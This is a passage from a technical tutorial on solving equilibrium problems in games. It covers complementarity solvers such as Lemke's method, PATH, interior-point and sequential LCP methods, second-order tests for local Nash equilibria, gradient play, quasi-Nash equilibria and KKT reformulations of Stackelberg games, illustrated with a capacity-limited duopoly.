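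4. Stop when t reaches zero, because the current z then solves the original problem.

In the duopoly, z = (q1, q2, ν), where ν is the multiplier on firm 2's capacity. Adding t amounts to taxing each unit of output by t and raising firm 2's capacity to 3.5 + t. With a tax of 12, neither firm produces. Lemke's method follows the equilibrium as the tax and the extra capacity disappear.

| t | q1 | q2 | ν | What happens |
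|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both firms are about to start producing |
| 0.375 | 3.875 | 3.875 | 0 | Firm 2 reaches its capacity of 3.5 + t |
| 0 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 0.75 | The artificial variable is gone |

The two firms start together because they have the same costs. Without a consistent rule for breaking such ties, the method can cycle through the same pivots forever. In larger problems, t may rise as well as fall.

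The method fails if a variable can increase without limit before any other variable reaches zero. This cannot happen if M is positive semidefinite (z · Mz ≥ 0 for every z) and some z ≥ 0 makes Mz + m nonnegative. With a good tie-breaking rule, the method then reaches a solution after finitely many pivots, although the number can be very large. The closely related Lemke-Howson algorithm of 1964 finds an equilibrium of any two-player matrix game.

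### Newton's method and PATH

If firm 1 now has a production cost of q1³/3, its marginal cost is q1² and its condition becomes q1² + 2q1 + q2 = 12, which is no longer linear. Newton's method for complementarity problems replaces Φ with its linear approximation at the current point, keeping the bounds and the ⊥ conditions unchanged. It then solves the resulting linear complementarity problem and repeats from that solution.

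If firm 1's current output is a, the linear approximation of q1² is 2a·q1 − a². Each step therefore solves a duopoly in which firm 1's condition is (2 + 2a)q1 + q2 = 12 + a² and firm 2's is unchanged. The first step starts from zero output, so a = 0 and the linear problem is the original duopoly, which Lemke's method has just solved.

| Step | Linear condition for firm 1 | Solution (q1, q2) | Error in q1 |
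|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2q1 + q2 = 12 | (4.25, 3.5) | 2.17 |
| 2 | 10.5q1 + q2 = 30.06 | (2.530, 3.5) | 0.45 |
| 3 | 7.06q1 + q2 = 18.40 | (2.111, 3.5) | 0.028 |
| 4 | 6.22q1 + q2 = 16.45 | (2.0823, 3.5) | 0.0001 |

The exact solution is q1 = √9.5 − 1 ≈ 2.0822. The first step puts firm 2 at its capacity, and after that each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one, which is called quadratic convergence. Newton's method converges this way near a solution if the linear problem at the solution has a locally unique answer that varies smoothly with the data, a property known as strong regularity.

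Several researchers proposed versions of this method in the 1970s and 1980s, and Rutherford describes two solvers based on it. MILES solves the linear problem and, if the full step makes matters worse, backs up along the straight line to the previous point. PATH, the better known of the two, backs up along a bent path instead. PATH first rewrites the MCP as an equation. For any point v, let π(v) be the nearest point within the bounds. The equation is

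Φ(π(v)) + v − π(v) = 0,

and its left-hand side is called the normal map. In the original duopoly, v = (4.25, 4.25) solves the equation. The nearest permitted point is the equilibrium (4.25, 3.5), and the overshoot of 0.75 is the multiplier on firm 2's capacity.

The normal map bends wherever a bound becomes active or inactive. According to the NEOS Server, which runs optimisation software for the public, PATH linearises the map, generates a path from the current point to the solution of the linear problem, and searches back along it if necessary. The search is "non-monotone", so the error may rise temporarily. Following the bends lets PATH account for changes in the active bounds that a straight line would miss.

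Ferris, Kanzow and Munson (1998) placed PATH within a general scheme that is well defined for every MCP, keeps every iterate within the bounds, and converges from distant starting points under suitable conditions, which can fail in practice. Rutherford notes that neither MILES nor PATH always converges, and having both helps because they may take different routes from the same starting point. Modellers usually test a small prototype before building the full model.

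### Cycles, stalls and singular Jacobians

Newton's method can fail to converge even when a game has only one equilibrium. Suppose player 1 minimises x⁴ − 2x² + 2x, and player 2 copies player 1 by minimising (y − x)². The first-order conditions are 4x³ − 4x + 2 = 0 and y = x, and their only solution is x = y ≈ −1.19. Newton's method gets within 0.004 of this solution in two steps from x = −1, but from x = 1 it cycles endlessly through 0.75, 0.5 and 1.

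The usual fix is to shorten steps that do not reduce some measure of error, called a merit function. A player's cost can be part of this measure when there is only one player, but not in a game, as Diao and colleagues show with the game in which best responses double. At (1, −1.5) the two costs are −1 and −1.875, while at the equilibrium both are zero, so a solver that required both costs to fall could not reach the equilibrium from there.

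Solvers therefore usually measure the residual, the amount by which the joint conditions fail to hold. Reducing it stops the cycle in the copying game, but a search that starts at x = 1 and accepts only steps that reduce the residual settles near x = 0.58. The left-hand side of player 1's condition has a local minimum of 0.46 there, so no small step reduces the residual, even though it is still well above zero. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the conditions, is also singular at this point, so the Newton step does not exist. The simplest remedy is to try another start, and any start close enough to x = −1.19 works.

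A singular Jacobian can also indicate a fault in the model, as it does in the channel game with separate multipliers. *Case Studies in Complementarity* (Ferris and Munson, 1998) explains how to use PATH's output to find such faults, as well as functions that are undefined near the solution and problems so badly scaled that rounding errors matter.

### Turning complementarity into equations

Instead of solving a linear complementarity problem at each step, we can remove the ⊥ conditions at the outset. The Fischer-Burmeister function is

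φ(a, b) = √(a² + b²) − a − b.

φ(a, b) is zero exactly when a and b are both nonnegative and at least one is zero. For example, φ(0, 2) = 0, while φ(1, 1) ≈ −0.59 and φ(−1, 0) = 2. Replacing every condition 0 ≤ h ⊥ μ ≥ 0 by φ(h, μ) = 0 turns the MCP into a system of equations with as many equations as unknowns.

The drawback of φ is its kink at (0, 0), which matters at biactive points. For example, minimising x² subject to x ≥ 0 gives the equation φ(x, 2x) = 0, whose left-hand side has slope −5.24 to the left of the solution and −0.76 to the right. Newton's method still works here because neither slope is zero. In general, semismooth Newton methods use one of the limiting Jacobians at a kink, and they converge quickly from a starting point near the solution if all the limiting Jacobians at the solution are nonsingular. φ² has no kink, so the sum of squared residuals is a convenient merit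 function.

Nonlinear least squares minimises that sum directly. If R is the list of residuals and J its Jacobian, the Levenberg-Marquardt method chooses the step d by solving

(JᵀJ + κI)d = −JᵀR, with κ > 0.

A small κ gives nearly a Newton step when J is nonsingular, and a large κ gives a short step downhill. The equation has a unique solution even if J is singular, so the method can handle the channel game with separate multipliers, where the equilibria form a line segment. The equilibrium it finds depends on the starting point. According to Fischer and colleagues, the method can converge quadratically even to such equilibria, provided that near them the residual is at least a fixed positive multiple of the distance from the solution set. For a related reformulation that uses min(h, μ) instead of φ, the analysis they cite also requires strict complementarity.

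These methods can stall at any local minimum of the squared residual, as in the copying game. They also face a separate obstacle in generalized Nash games, where some equilibria have no nearby points with a small KKT residual, as Bueno, Haeser and Rojas (2019) proved in *Optimality Conditions and Constraint Qualifications for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*. A solver that drives the KKT residual to zero cannot approach these equilibria. This obstacle does not arise in a single optimisation problem, because some points near any local minimum have an arbitrarily small KKT residual for suitable multipliers, even if the minimum itself has no multipliers. Salas's follower is an example, because it has a multiplier as soon as its constraint is loosened slightly.

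### Interior-point methods

Interior-point methods give each inequality a slack variable w, which must equal h(x) at the solution. They keep w and μ strictly positive and replace the complementarity condition wμ = 0 with wμ = τ for a small positive τ. They then take Newton steps on the smooth equations while reducing τ towards zero.

For example, if the problem is to minimise (x + 1)² subject to x ≥ 0, the conditions become 2(x + 1) = μ and xμ = τ. For τ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the solution is x ≈ 0.37, 0.048 and 0.005, with μ ≈ 2.73, 2.10 and 2.01. As τ approaches 0, these values approach the true solution, x = 0 with μ = 2.

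*On the Solution of the KKT Conditions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Dreves, Facchinei and colleagues, 2011) adapts an interior-point method called potential reduction to generalized Nash games. Each step combines a Newton step towards the solution with a correction that keeps the quantities that must stay positive in balance. The method halves the step until a potential function falls sufficiently. This function contains the logarithm of the squared residual, which falls as the KKT conditions come closer to holding, and subtracts the logarithms of the positive quantities, which stops any of them from reaching zero too early. The starting point may violate the game's constraints, because w only has to be positive and larger than h(x).

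Their convergence theorem shows that any limit point of the iterates satisfies the KKT conditions if the Jacobian is nonsingular at every interior point. It does not guarantee that a limit point exists, and the Jacobian can still be singular at the solution, which slows the last steps. A hybrid method from 2014 switches near a solution to steps that each solve a linear program. It can converge quadratically even when the equilibria are not isolated, under conditions that include a positive multiplier for at least one player on each active shared constraint.

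### A sequential method with a merit function

Diao and colleagues returned in January 2026 to the idea of solving a sequence of linear complementarity problems. They linearise every player's KKT conditions, as in Newton's method. Their main contribution is a merit function for generalized Nash games, with three parts:

- the squared size of the Lagrangian derivatives, multiplied by a penalty weight
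- the total violation of the constraints
- the sum of the products of constraints and multipliers, if this sum is positive.

The method takes the full step if the merit function falls enough, and otherwise halves the step until it does. Diao and colleagues prove that every limit point satisfies the KKT conditions under three assumptions. The linearised constraints must be satisfiable (strictly so at the limit), the penalty weight must be large enough, and the Jacobian with respect to the players' choices must, at every iterate, be nonsingular with a bounded inverse and satisfy a monotonicity condition. For a single player, the monotonicity condition requires positive curvature in the directions of the constraint gradients. The copying game violates the bounded-inverse requirement near x = 0.58.

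They also found a difficulty that does not arise at a local minimum of a single optimisation problem. In their four-player example, the equilibrium is isolated and stable under small changes to the KKT conditions. But from some points arbitrarily close to it, the linear problem's only solutions are far away, so a full Newton step leaves the neighbourhood.

Diao and colleagues compared their method with the 2011 interior-point method, a semismooth method, and an augmented Lagrangian method, which turns the shared constraints into penalties and solves a series of ordinary Nash games. They ran standard test problems on a personal computer, several from three starting points, with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and a limit of 30 minutes. Their tables contain 62 runs. The times below are in seconds.

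| | Sequential LCP | Augmented Lagrangian | Interior-point | Semismooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved, out of 62 | 62 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| Internet switching, 10 users | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| Arrow-Debreu economy, fastest version | 0.069 | 0.233 | 0.085 | 0.088 |
| Arrow-Debreu economy, slowest version | 2.98 | 582.9 | 0.89 | 66.0 |
| Problem labelled "Spam" | 12.9 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 7.7 |

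The sequential method was the fastest on about 85% of the problems, but most of these take a few hundredths of a second with any method. In all six runs where it needed more than 0.1 seconds, either the interior-point or the semismooth method was faster. Almost half of the problems have linear KKT conditions, which the sequential method solves in one step because its approximation is exact. The comparison did not include PATH, which uses the same kind of linearisation. The results are therefore good evidence that the sequential method is reliable on small problems, but they do not show that it is faster on large ones.

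### NashOpt and listing several equilibria

*NashOpt* (Bemporad, 2026) presents a Python library with two main methods for computing an equilibrium. For general nonlinear games, the library writes the KKT conditions with the Fischer-Burmeister function and minimises the squared residual by Levenberg-Marquardt, using automatic differentiation. The user can choose separate multipliers for each player or a common one.

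The other route is for linear-quadratic games, in which the constraints are linear and each player's cost is quadratic and convex in their own choices. The only nonlinear part of the KKT conditions is then the choice of which side of each ⊥ condition is zero. NashOpt represents this choice by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and requires

h(x) ≤ M(1 − δ) and μ ≤ Mδ

for a large constant M. If δ = 1, the constraint must be active, and if δ = 0, its multipliers must be zero. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. Standard software can search through the combinations of δ systematically and rule out many of them without checking each one.

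This method needs no starting point and cannot get stuck at a local minimum of the residual. After finding an equilibrium, the user can add a constraint that forbids its combination of δ values and solve again to look for another. Bemporad found three equilibria this way in a game with four shared constraints and three players, each controlling two variables. Each equilibrium took 5 to 10 milliseconds to find on a laptop. In one of them, players 2 and 3 choose as if the shared constraints did not exist, and only player 1 adjusts to satisfy them. In the other two, player 1 chooses without regard to the shared constraints while the other players adjust.

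For the same game's variational equilibrium, the mixed-integer program took 8 milliseconds and Levenberg-Marquardt took 230. On random games with more players and twice as many shared constraints as players, the mixed-integer program was about 100 times faster than least squares. Its advantage shrinks as constraints are added, because each one adds another δ. With five players and up to 300 shared constraints, its solution times grew faster than those of a third method in the library, which updates the players one at a time and adjusts common multipliers after each round. In a control problem with ten players, general-purpose least squares took 6 seconds to find a solution that a specialised method found in 0.11 seconds. Bemporad does not report how often least squares fails from a random start.

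The procedure can miss equilibria because it finds at most one for each combination of δ values, and with shared constraints a single combination can have infinitely many. In the three-player game, the variational equilibrium has the same active constraints as one of the three listed equilibria, so forbidding that combination excludes the variational equilibrium too. The constant M can also exclude equilibria if it is too small. In the equilibrium where player 1 does all the adjusting, player 1's multiplier is about 27.6, so the program would have excluded this equilibrium without warning if M were 10.

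## Checking whether the solution is a local Nash equilibrium

A solver that solves the MCP has found choices and multipliers that satisfy every player's KKT conditions. To first order, no player can then lower their cost with a small permitted change. The player may still not be at a minimum. Take the following game, in which player 1 would like x and y to have opposite signs and player 2 copies player 1:

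- player 1 chooses x to minimise x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy/4
- player 2 chooses y to minimise (y − x)²/2

The first-order conditions are x³ − x + y/4 = 0 and y = x. Together they give x³ = 3x/4, so x is 0 or ±√3/2 ≈ ±0.866. The second derivative is 3x² − 1 for player 1's cost and 1 for player 2's.

| Point (x, y) | Second derivative for player 1 | Cost to player 1 | Lowest cost to player 1 against this y |
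|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −0.25, at x = ±1 |
| (0.866, 0.866) | 1.25 | −0.05 | −0.48, at x ≈ −1.09 |
| (−0.866, −0.866) | 1.25 | −0.05 | −0.48, at x ≈ 1.09 |

The first point is a local maximum for player 1. The other two are local Nash equilibria, but at either one player 1 would gain by moving to the other side of zero. A Nash equilibrium would have to satisfy the first-order conditions, which only these three points do, so this game has no Nash equilibrium.

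Newton's method can easily converge to the local maximum at (0, 0). It does so from any starting x between −0.387 and 0.387, whatever the starting y. From x = 0.3, the next three values of x are about −0.11, 0.004 and −0.0000002, and the residual is then practically zero.

If every player's problem is convex, a KKT point is already a Nash equilibrium. Somewhat weaker conditions also work. For example, the function x²/(1 + x²) is not convex, but its derivative is zero only at its global minimum. *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, by Chao and Etesami, studies the n-sided PL condition, under which each player's squared gradient is at least a fixed positive multiple of what that player could gain by switching to a best response. Under this condition, no player can gain by switching if all the gradients are zero. The quartic game violates it, since player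 1's gradient is zero at (0.866, 0.866) but the player could still gain 0.43.

### The second-order test

Without constraints, the test uses the matrix Hᵢ of second derivatives of player i's cost with respect to player i's own variables. Ratliff and colleagues prove the necessary condition that at a local Nash equilibrium every player's gradient is zero and every Hᵢ is positive semidefinite, meaning d · Hᵢd ≥ 0 for every direction d. The sufficient condition is that the gradients are zero and d · Hᵢd > 0 for every player i and every nonzero d. The point is then a strict local Nash equilibrium, which they call a differential Nash equilibrium. The test doesn't use mixed derivatives such as ∂²f₁/∂x∂y because it changes only one player's variables at a time.

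With constraints, the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the player's Lagrangian replaces that of the cost, and only some directions matter. They form the critical cone, which contains every direction d in the player's own variables such that

- ∇c · d = 0 for every equality constraint c
- ∇h · d = 0 for every active inequality constraint h with a positive multiplier
- ∇h · d ≥ 0 for every active inequality constraint h with a zero multiplier.

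To first order, moving in these directions satisfies the constraints and leaves the cost unchanged, while moving in any other direction either violates a constraint or raises the cost.

Let H be the Hessian of the Lagrangian. At a local minimum where LICQ holds, d · Hd ≥ 0 for every d in the critical cone. If the KKT conditions hold and d · Hd > 0 for every nonzero d in the cone, the player is at a strict local minimum, even without a constraint qualification. Some points satisfy the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and second derivatives cannot determine whether those points are local minima. For example, x⁴ and −x⁴ both have a second derivative of zero at x = 0, but x⁴ has a minimum there and −x⁴ has a maximum.

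The second-order check needs the Hessian of the Lagrangian, rather than that of the cost, because following a curved constraint can change the cost to second order. Suppose a player places a vehicle at (a, b), has cost a² + 4b², and must stay outside a disc, a² + b² ≥ 1. The point (0, 1) satisfies the KKT conditions with multiplier 4, and its critical cone contains the directions (d, 0). In these directions the cost has second derivative 2, but the Lagrangian, a² + 4b² − 4(a² + b² − 1) = 4 − 3a², has second derivative −6. So (0, 1) is not a local minimum, and the vehicle can lower its cost from 4 to 1 by moving round the disc to (1, 0). If the constraints are linear, the cost and the Lagrangian have the same Hessian.

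The same point is a local generalized Nash equilibrium as Scarabaggio and colleagues define it for games with convex costs. They compare a player's choice with the alternatives that satisfy the linearised constraint, which here is b ≥ 1, and (0, 1) has the lowest cost among these. The equilibria under their definition are the KKT points, so these points still need the second-order test.

In the duopoly, firm 2 produces at capacity with a multiplier of 0.75. Because this multiplier is positive and the firm has only one variable, its critical cone contains only d = 0, and the second-order condition holds automatically. For the same reason, a player who minimises −x² between −1 and 1 satisfies the condition at x = 1, but not at x = 0, where neither bound is active.

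If strict complementarity holds, the critical cone is a linear subspace, and one can check that all eigenvalues of ZᵀHZ are positive, where the columns of Z form a basis of that subspace. Biactive constraints make the test harder. Suppose a player minimises a² + b² + 4ab with a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. At (0, 0) the Hessian has eigenvalues 6 and −2, but the negative one belongs to the direction (1, −1), which the constraints forbid, so the point is a strict minimum. In practice, one can first ignore the biactive constraints. If the Hessian is positive on the resulting larger set of directions, the player's solution passes the test. If not, one has to search the cone for a direction of negative curvature, which can be hard when there are many biactive constraints.

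### Equilibria that small errors destroy

If a smooth function has a positive definite Hessian at a local minimum, it has no other local minimum nearby. In a game, however, a strict Nash equilibrium can have others arbitrarily close to it. Ratliff and colleagues describe two people who heat adjoining rooms, with costs x²/2 − xy and y²/2 − xy. Each does best by matching the other, so every point with x = y is a strict Nash equilibrium. If we add 0.01x to the first person's cost, that person wants x = y − 0.01 while the other still wants y = x, so the game no longer has an equilibrium.

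The joint Jacobian, which also contains the mixed derivatives, is singular in the heating game. This is a warning sign because Ratliff and colleagues prove that if the Jacobian is nonsingular at a differential Nash equilibrium, the equilibrium is isolated and moves only slightly under a small smooth change in the costs. They add that this is the typical case in unconstrained games with finitely many variables. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for almost all two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. This conclusion does not carry over to games with shared constraints and separate multipliers, such as the channel game, where a whole segment of equilibria is normal.

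### What gradient play converges to

In gradient play, all players repeatedly take a small step down the slope of their own cost. Researchers use it both as an algorithm and as a model of how people or programs learn. It might seem that a point where such players settle must be a local equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, prove otherwise with a family of quadratic games that includes this one:

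- player 1 chooses x to minimise x² + 2xy
- player 2 chooses y to minimise −y²/2 − 2xy

At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, but player 2's cost is at a maximum, so player 2 would gain by moving either way. Gradient play still converges to (0, 0). When y rises, player 1 lowers x, which reverses player 2's slope and brings y back. With steps of 0.1 times the slope, the distance to (0, 0) shrinks by about 4% per step on average.

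Gradient play converges to a point from nearby starts when all eigenvalues of the joint Jacobian have positive real parts. These eigenvalues depend on the mixed derivatives, but the second-order test uses only each player's own block of the matrix, so a point can pass either test and fail the other.

Conversely, gradient play can fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium, as happens in a variant of the heating game. Ratliff and colleagues let a building manager add (a/2)(x − τ)² and (a/2)(y − τ)² to the two costs to steer both rooms to temperature τ. With a = −0.5, (τ, τ) is a strict Nash equilibrium, but under gradient play almost any small disturbance sends both temperatures away from it. When a is positive, they converge to it. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient play with small enough steps reaches such an unstable equilibrium only from a set of starting points with zero volume.

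Their results for unconstrained games, leaving aside degenerate cases, are as follows.

| Type of game | Does every local Nash equilibrium attract gradient play? | Is every attracting point a local Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| General | No | No |
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| Potential game | No | Yes |

Gradient play may also never converge. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that gradient play in a three-player game can produce the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

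They regard convergence to points that are not equilibria as an undesirable artefact of the algorithm that may have no relevance to the game. But (0, 0) in the example above solves a related game in which player 2 commits first. Player 1 then responds with x = −y, so player 2's cost becomes 3y²/2, which is smallest at y = 0. *Optimality and Stability in Non-convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) compares local Nash equilibria with local minimax points, the zero-sum version of local Stackelberg equilibria. Both satisfy the same stationarity conditions, so we cannot tell from these conditions alone which game a point solves. When the follower has constraints, the leader's problem also needs its own stationarity tests.

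### Quasi-Nash equilibrium

*Joint Sensing and Power Allocation in Nonconvex Cognitive Radio Games* (Pang and Scutari, 2012) treats solutions of the joint KKT conditions as a solution concept in its own right, the quasi-Nash equilibrium. The players are radio users who may transmit only on channels that the licence holders are not using. Each player solves a nonconvex problem to choose how long to listen, how strong a signal must be to count as a licence holder's, and how much power to put on each channel.

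Pang and Scutari prove that their game has a quasi-Nash equilibrium whenever the constraints can be met. Every local Nash equilibrium of the game is also a quasi-Nash equilibrium, but the converse requires second-order conditions. At a quasi-Nash equilibrium of this game, no user can gain by changing only the listening time, only the thresholds or only the powers, but a user might still gain by changing several of them together. For example, changing only a or only b from (0, 0) does not lower the unconstrained function a² + b² + 4ab, but moving to (1, −1) lowers it to −2.

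In simulations with 15 users and 1,024 channels, the quasi-Nash equilibria gave much higher total data rates than earlier designs, more than double when the interference limits were strict. The earlier designs did not optimise the listening phase, so this is good evidence for the richer model, which does. The comparison does not show how much a user could gain by deviating.

Quasi-Nash equilibria are useful mainly because their existence is much easier to prove. *Equilibrium Invariance, Proximality, and Surrogation* (2026) extends the concept to costs with kinks and proves existence when each player has a fixed, compact, convex set of choices and a weakly convex cost. A cost is weakly convex if adding a large enough multiple of the squared norm makes it convex, and smooth costs on such sets meet this condition. The quartic game with both choices restricted to [−2, 2] must therefore have a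 quasi-Nash equilibrium, and it has three, although it has no Nash equilibrium.

A quasi-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the following cases:

- Every player's problem is convex, or has one of the weaker properties described above.
- The game has only one quasi-Nash equilibrium and is known to have a Nash equilibrium that satisfies a constraint qualification. The two must then coincide.

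The second case needs both parts, as the quadratic game above shows: it has a single quasi-Nash equilibrium, (0, 0), but no local Nash equilibrium. The companion paper *Joint Sensing and Power Allocation in Nonconvex Cognitive Radio Games* (Scutari and Pang, 2012) supplies the existence part for the radio game. It gives conditions under which each player has a single best response that varies continuously with the others' choices, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a Nash equilibrium. This argument fails for the quartic game because player 1's best response jumps from 1 to −1 as y passes through zero.

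*Computing Quasi-Nash Equilibria via Gradient-Response Schemes* (Xiao and Shanbhag, 2025) studies costs that are averages over random events. Its gradient methods converge to a quasi-Nash equilibrium under a growth condition, and to a Nash equilibrium if the game also has a potential function and satisfies the stronger condition of pseudomonotonicity.

### Prediction or by-product

Researchers disagree about whether a local equilibrium is a reasonable prediction of behaviour or just what the available algorithms can compute. Ratliff and colleagues defend it as a prediction for players who look only at nearby alternatives, and add that a nondegenerate one persists despite small errors in the model. Pang and Scutari object that the known conditions for its existence are too abstract to verify in realistic applications, so an engineer who relies on one cannot know how the system will behave.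 But the quasi-Nash equilibria they prefer include points like (0, 0) in the quartic game, where player 1 could gain by moving in either direction. Sometimes the stated reason for choosing an equilibrium concept is computational. For example, *Secure Transmissions Using Artificial Noise in MIMO Wiretap Interference Channel* (2016), which studies how to protect radio links from eavesdroppers, adopts quasi-Nash equilibrium because its algorithm finds only a stationary point of each link's problem.

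How well a local equilibrium predicts play depends on which moves the players can find and make. In the quartic game, players who adjust gradually from near (0.866, 0.866) settle there. If they instead take turns choosing their best responses, player 1 jumps to −1.09, player 2 follows, and they end up alternating between about 1.118 and −1.118 forever. Even for gradual players, the local equilibrium is a good prediction only if their adjustment process converges to it from nearby points, which the second-order test does not check.

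### A practical checklist

1. **Residual.** Recompute it from the original costs and constraints, in sensible units. A small residual does not always mean that the solution is close. If a player minimises x⁴/4, the slope at x = 0.01 is only 0.000001.
2. **Multiplier signs.** Convert them to one convention first, because software packages differ. A multiplier with the wrong sign means that the player would gain by moving away from the constraint. If a constraint's slack and multiplier are both within the solver's tolerance of zero, treat the constraint as biactive.
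3. **Second-order test.** Apply it to each player separately, and check whether the joint Jacobian is close to singular. If a player fails, minimise that player's cost locally with the others held fixed, then restart the solver from the result. In the quartic game, this takes player 1 from 0 to 1 or −1. From x = 1, two Newton steps reach 0.867.
4. **Global best-response search.** Hold the other players fixed and look for each player's best alternative anywhere in the permitted set. A grid is enough for one or two variables, while larger problems need many local searches or a global solver. Local searches can show that a point is not a Nash equilibrium, but they cannot prove that it is one. If a global solver proves that no player can gain more than ε, the point is an ε-Nash equilibrium, which may be good enough when ε is small compared with the costs at stake.
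5. **Restarts.** Run the solver from widely spread starting points and apply the same tests to every distinct solution. In the quartic game, the starting point decides whether the solver returns 0.866, −0.866 or the local maximum, so a single run can be misleading. Even many restarts cannot prove that the list of equilibria is complete.

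## Writing a Stackelberg game as one optimisation problem

A Stackelberg game is usually written as one optimisation problem by making the follower's KKT conditions constraints in the leader's problem. These constraints account for how the follower will respond to the leader's choice. Stacking both players' KKT conditions would leave out this response, because the tests for a Nash equilibrium change one player's choice and hold the others fixed.

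### Replacing the follower by its KKT conditions

Suppose the leader chooses x from a set X to minimise F(x, y). The follower then chooses y to minimise f(x, y), subject to c(x, y) = 0 and h(x, y) ≥ 0. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write the follower's Lagrangian, L = f(x, y) − λ · c(x, y) − μ · h(x, y).
2. Write the follower's KKT conditions, differentiating L with respect to y only.
3. Let the leader minimise F(x, y) over x, y, λ and μ, subject to these conditions.

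The leader's problem is then to minimise F(x, y) subject to

- x in X
- ∇ᵧL(x, y, λ, μ) = 0
- c(x, y) = 0
- 0 ≤ h(x, y) ⊥ μ ≥ 0

This is a mathematical program with complementarity constraints, or MPCC. The leader formally chooses the follower's action and multipliers as well, but the constraints require them to satisfy the follower's KKT conditions. Salas proves that the MPCC and the original game have the same global solutions if, for every x in X, the follower's problem is convex and satisfies a constraint qualification. Without these assumptions, the two problems can have different solutions, and their local solutions can differ even when the assumptions hold.

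The GAMS extension that builds the MCP for a Nash game can also carry out the first two steps here and pass the MPCC to a solver, as GAMS's *Bilevel Programs* explains. The extension does not check that the follower's problem is convex. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) presents a Python package that does, by accepting a follower's problem only if the user has built it from functions and operations that guarantee convexity.

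### The duopoly with firm 1 leading

Firm 2's KKT conditions are the same as in the Nash version. Firm 1 chooses q1, q2, μ2 and ν to maximise (12 − q1 − q2) · q1 subject to

- q1 ≥ 0
- q1 + 2q2 − 12 − μ2 + ν = 0
- 0 ≤ q2 ⊥ μ2 ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ 3.5 − q2 ⊥ ν ≥ 0

Firm 1's own first-order condition has gone, and its profit is now the objective. If q1 is below 12, firm 2 produces something, so μ2 = 0. The last condition then leaves two cases:

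- Firm 2 is at capacity, with q2 = 3.5 and ν = 5 − q1. This requires q1 ≤ 5. Firm 1's profit is (8.5 − q1) · q1, which peaks at q1 = 4.25.
- Firm 2 has spare capacity, with ν = 0 and q2 = 6 − q1/2. This requires q1 ≥ 5. Firm 1's profit is (6 − q1/2) · q1, which peaks at q1 = 6.

| q1 | Firm 2's response q2 | Multiplier ν | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 16.5 |
| 4.25 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 18.0625 |
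| 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 5.5 | 3.25 | 0 | 17.875 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 0 | 17.5 |

The game has two local Stackelberg equilibria, (4.25, 3.5) and (6, 3). Between them, at q1 = 5, firm 2's response has a kink and firm 1's profit has a local minimum. This point is biactive because firm 2 is at capacity and ν is zero.

The first solution is also the Nash equilibrium. Firm 2 stays at capacity when firm 1 changes its output slightly, so leading brings no advantage near this solution. The second is not a Nash equilibrium, because if firm 2's output were fixed at 3 units, firm 1 would prefer to make 4.5 and earn 20.25. Firm 1 makes 6 because firm 2 has spare capacity there and would replace half of any small cut in firm 1's output.

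Without the capacity limit, Salas's formulas for the duopoly give (6, 3) as the only solution. Firm 1 then earns 18 by leading, compared with 16 in the simultaneous game. With the limit of 3.5, (4.25, 3.5) is slightly better for firm 1 than (6, 3). If firm 2's capacity were 3.6, firm 1 could earn at most 17.64 with firm 2 at capacity, so it would produce 6 instead. The two solutions are equally profitable for firm 1 when firm 2's capacity is about 3.515. A small error in measuring that capacity could therefore change firm 1's best output by more than 40%, although it would cost firm 1 very little profit.

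When firm 2 is at capacity, firm 1 gains from a low output because firm 2 cannot produce more to replace it. *On the Inefficiency of Forward Markets in Leader-Follower Competition* (2016) studies a larger market with several leaders and capacity-limited followers, where firms also strategically withhold production.

### Several followers

If several followers choose simultaneously after the leader, the KKT conditions of all the followers replace those of the single follower. Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) prove in *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games* that the resulting MPCC has the same global solutions as the game if every follower's problem is convex and satisfies Slater's condition for every choice by the leader.

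Suppose a third firm with the same capacity as firm 2 joins the market as a second follower. When neither follower is at capacity, their conditions are

- q1 + 2q2 + q3 = 12
- q1 + q2 + 2q3 = 12

Each follower therefore produces (12 − q1)/3, and firm 1's profit is q1(12 − q1)/3. This profit is largest at q1 = 6, where each follower produces 2 and firm 1 earns 12. The capacity limits bind only if q1 is below 1.5, where firm 1's profit still increases with q1, so this game has only one local solution.

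*Optimization Problems with Equilibrium Constraints* (Leyffer, 2016) gives an example in which a government sets tax rates on seven goods, including beer and ballet, to maximise its revenue. The followers are students and professors, who spend limited budgets on the goods they prefer. The government's problem includes each group's KKT conditions, and the multiplier on a group's budget measures how much that group would value a little more money.

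A game with several followers may look harder than a game with one, but Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, show how to merge the followers into one. Simply minimising the sum of their costs would make them cooperate. Instead, the leader also chooses a copy ŷ of all the followers' actions, and the merged follower minimises

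Σᵢ fᵢ(x, yᵢ, ŷ₋ᵢ).

In each term, only follower i's own action varies, because the other actions are fixed at the copy ŷ. The merged follower may not raise any individual cost above its value at ŷ, and the leader must choose ŷ so that y = ŷ. At such a point, every follower is playing a best response to the others. The merged problem is convex if the followers' problems are convex, and linear if they are linear. The result holds only if the leader chooses among the followers' equilibria when there are several.

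### When the follower has several best responses

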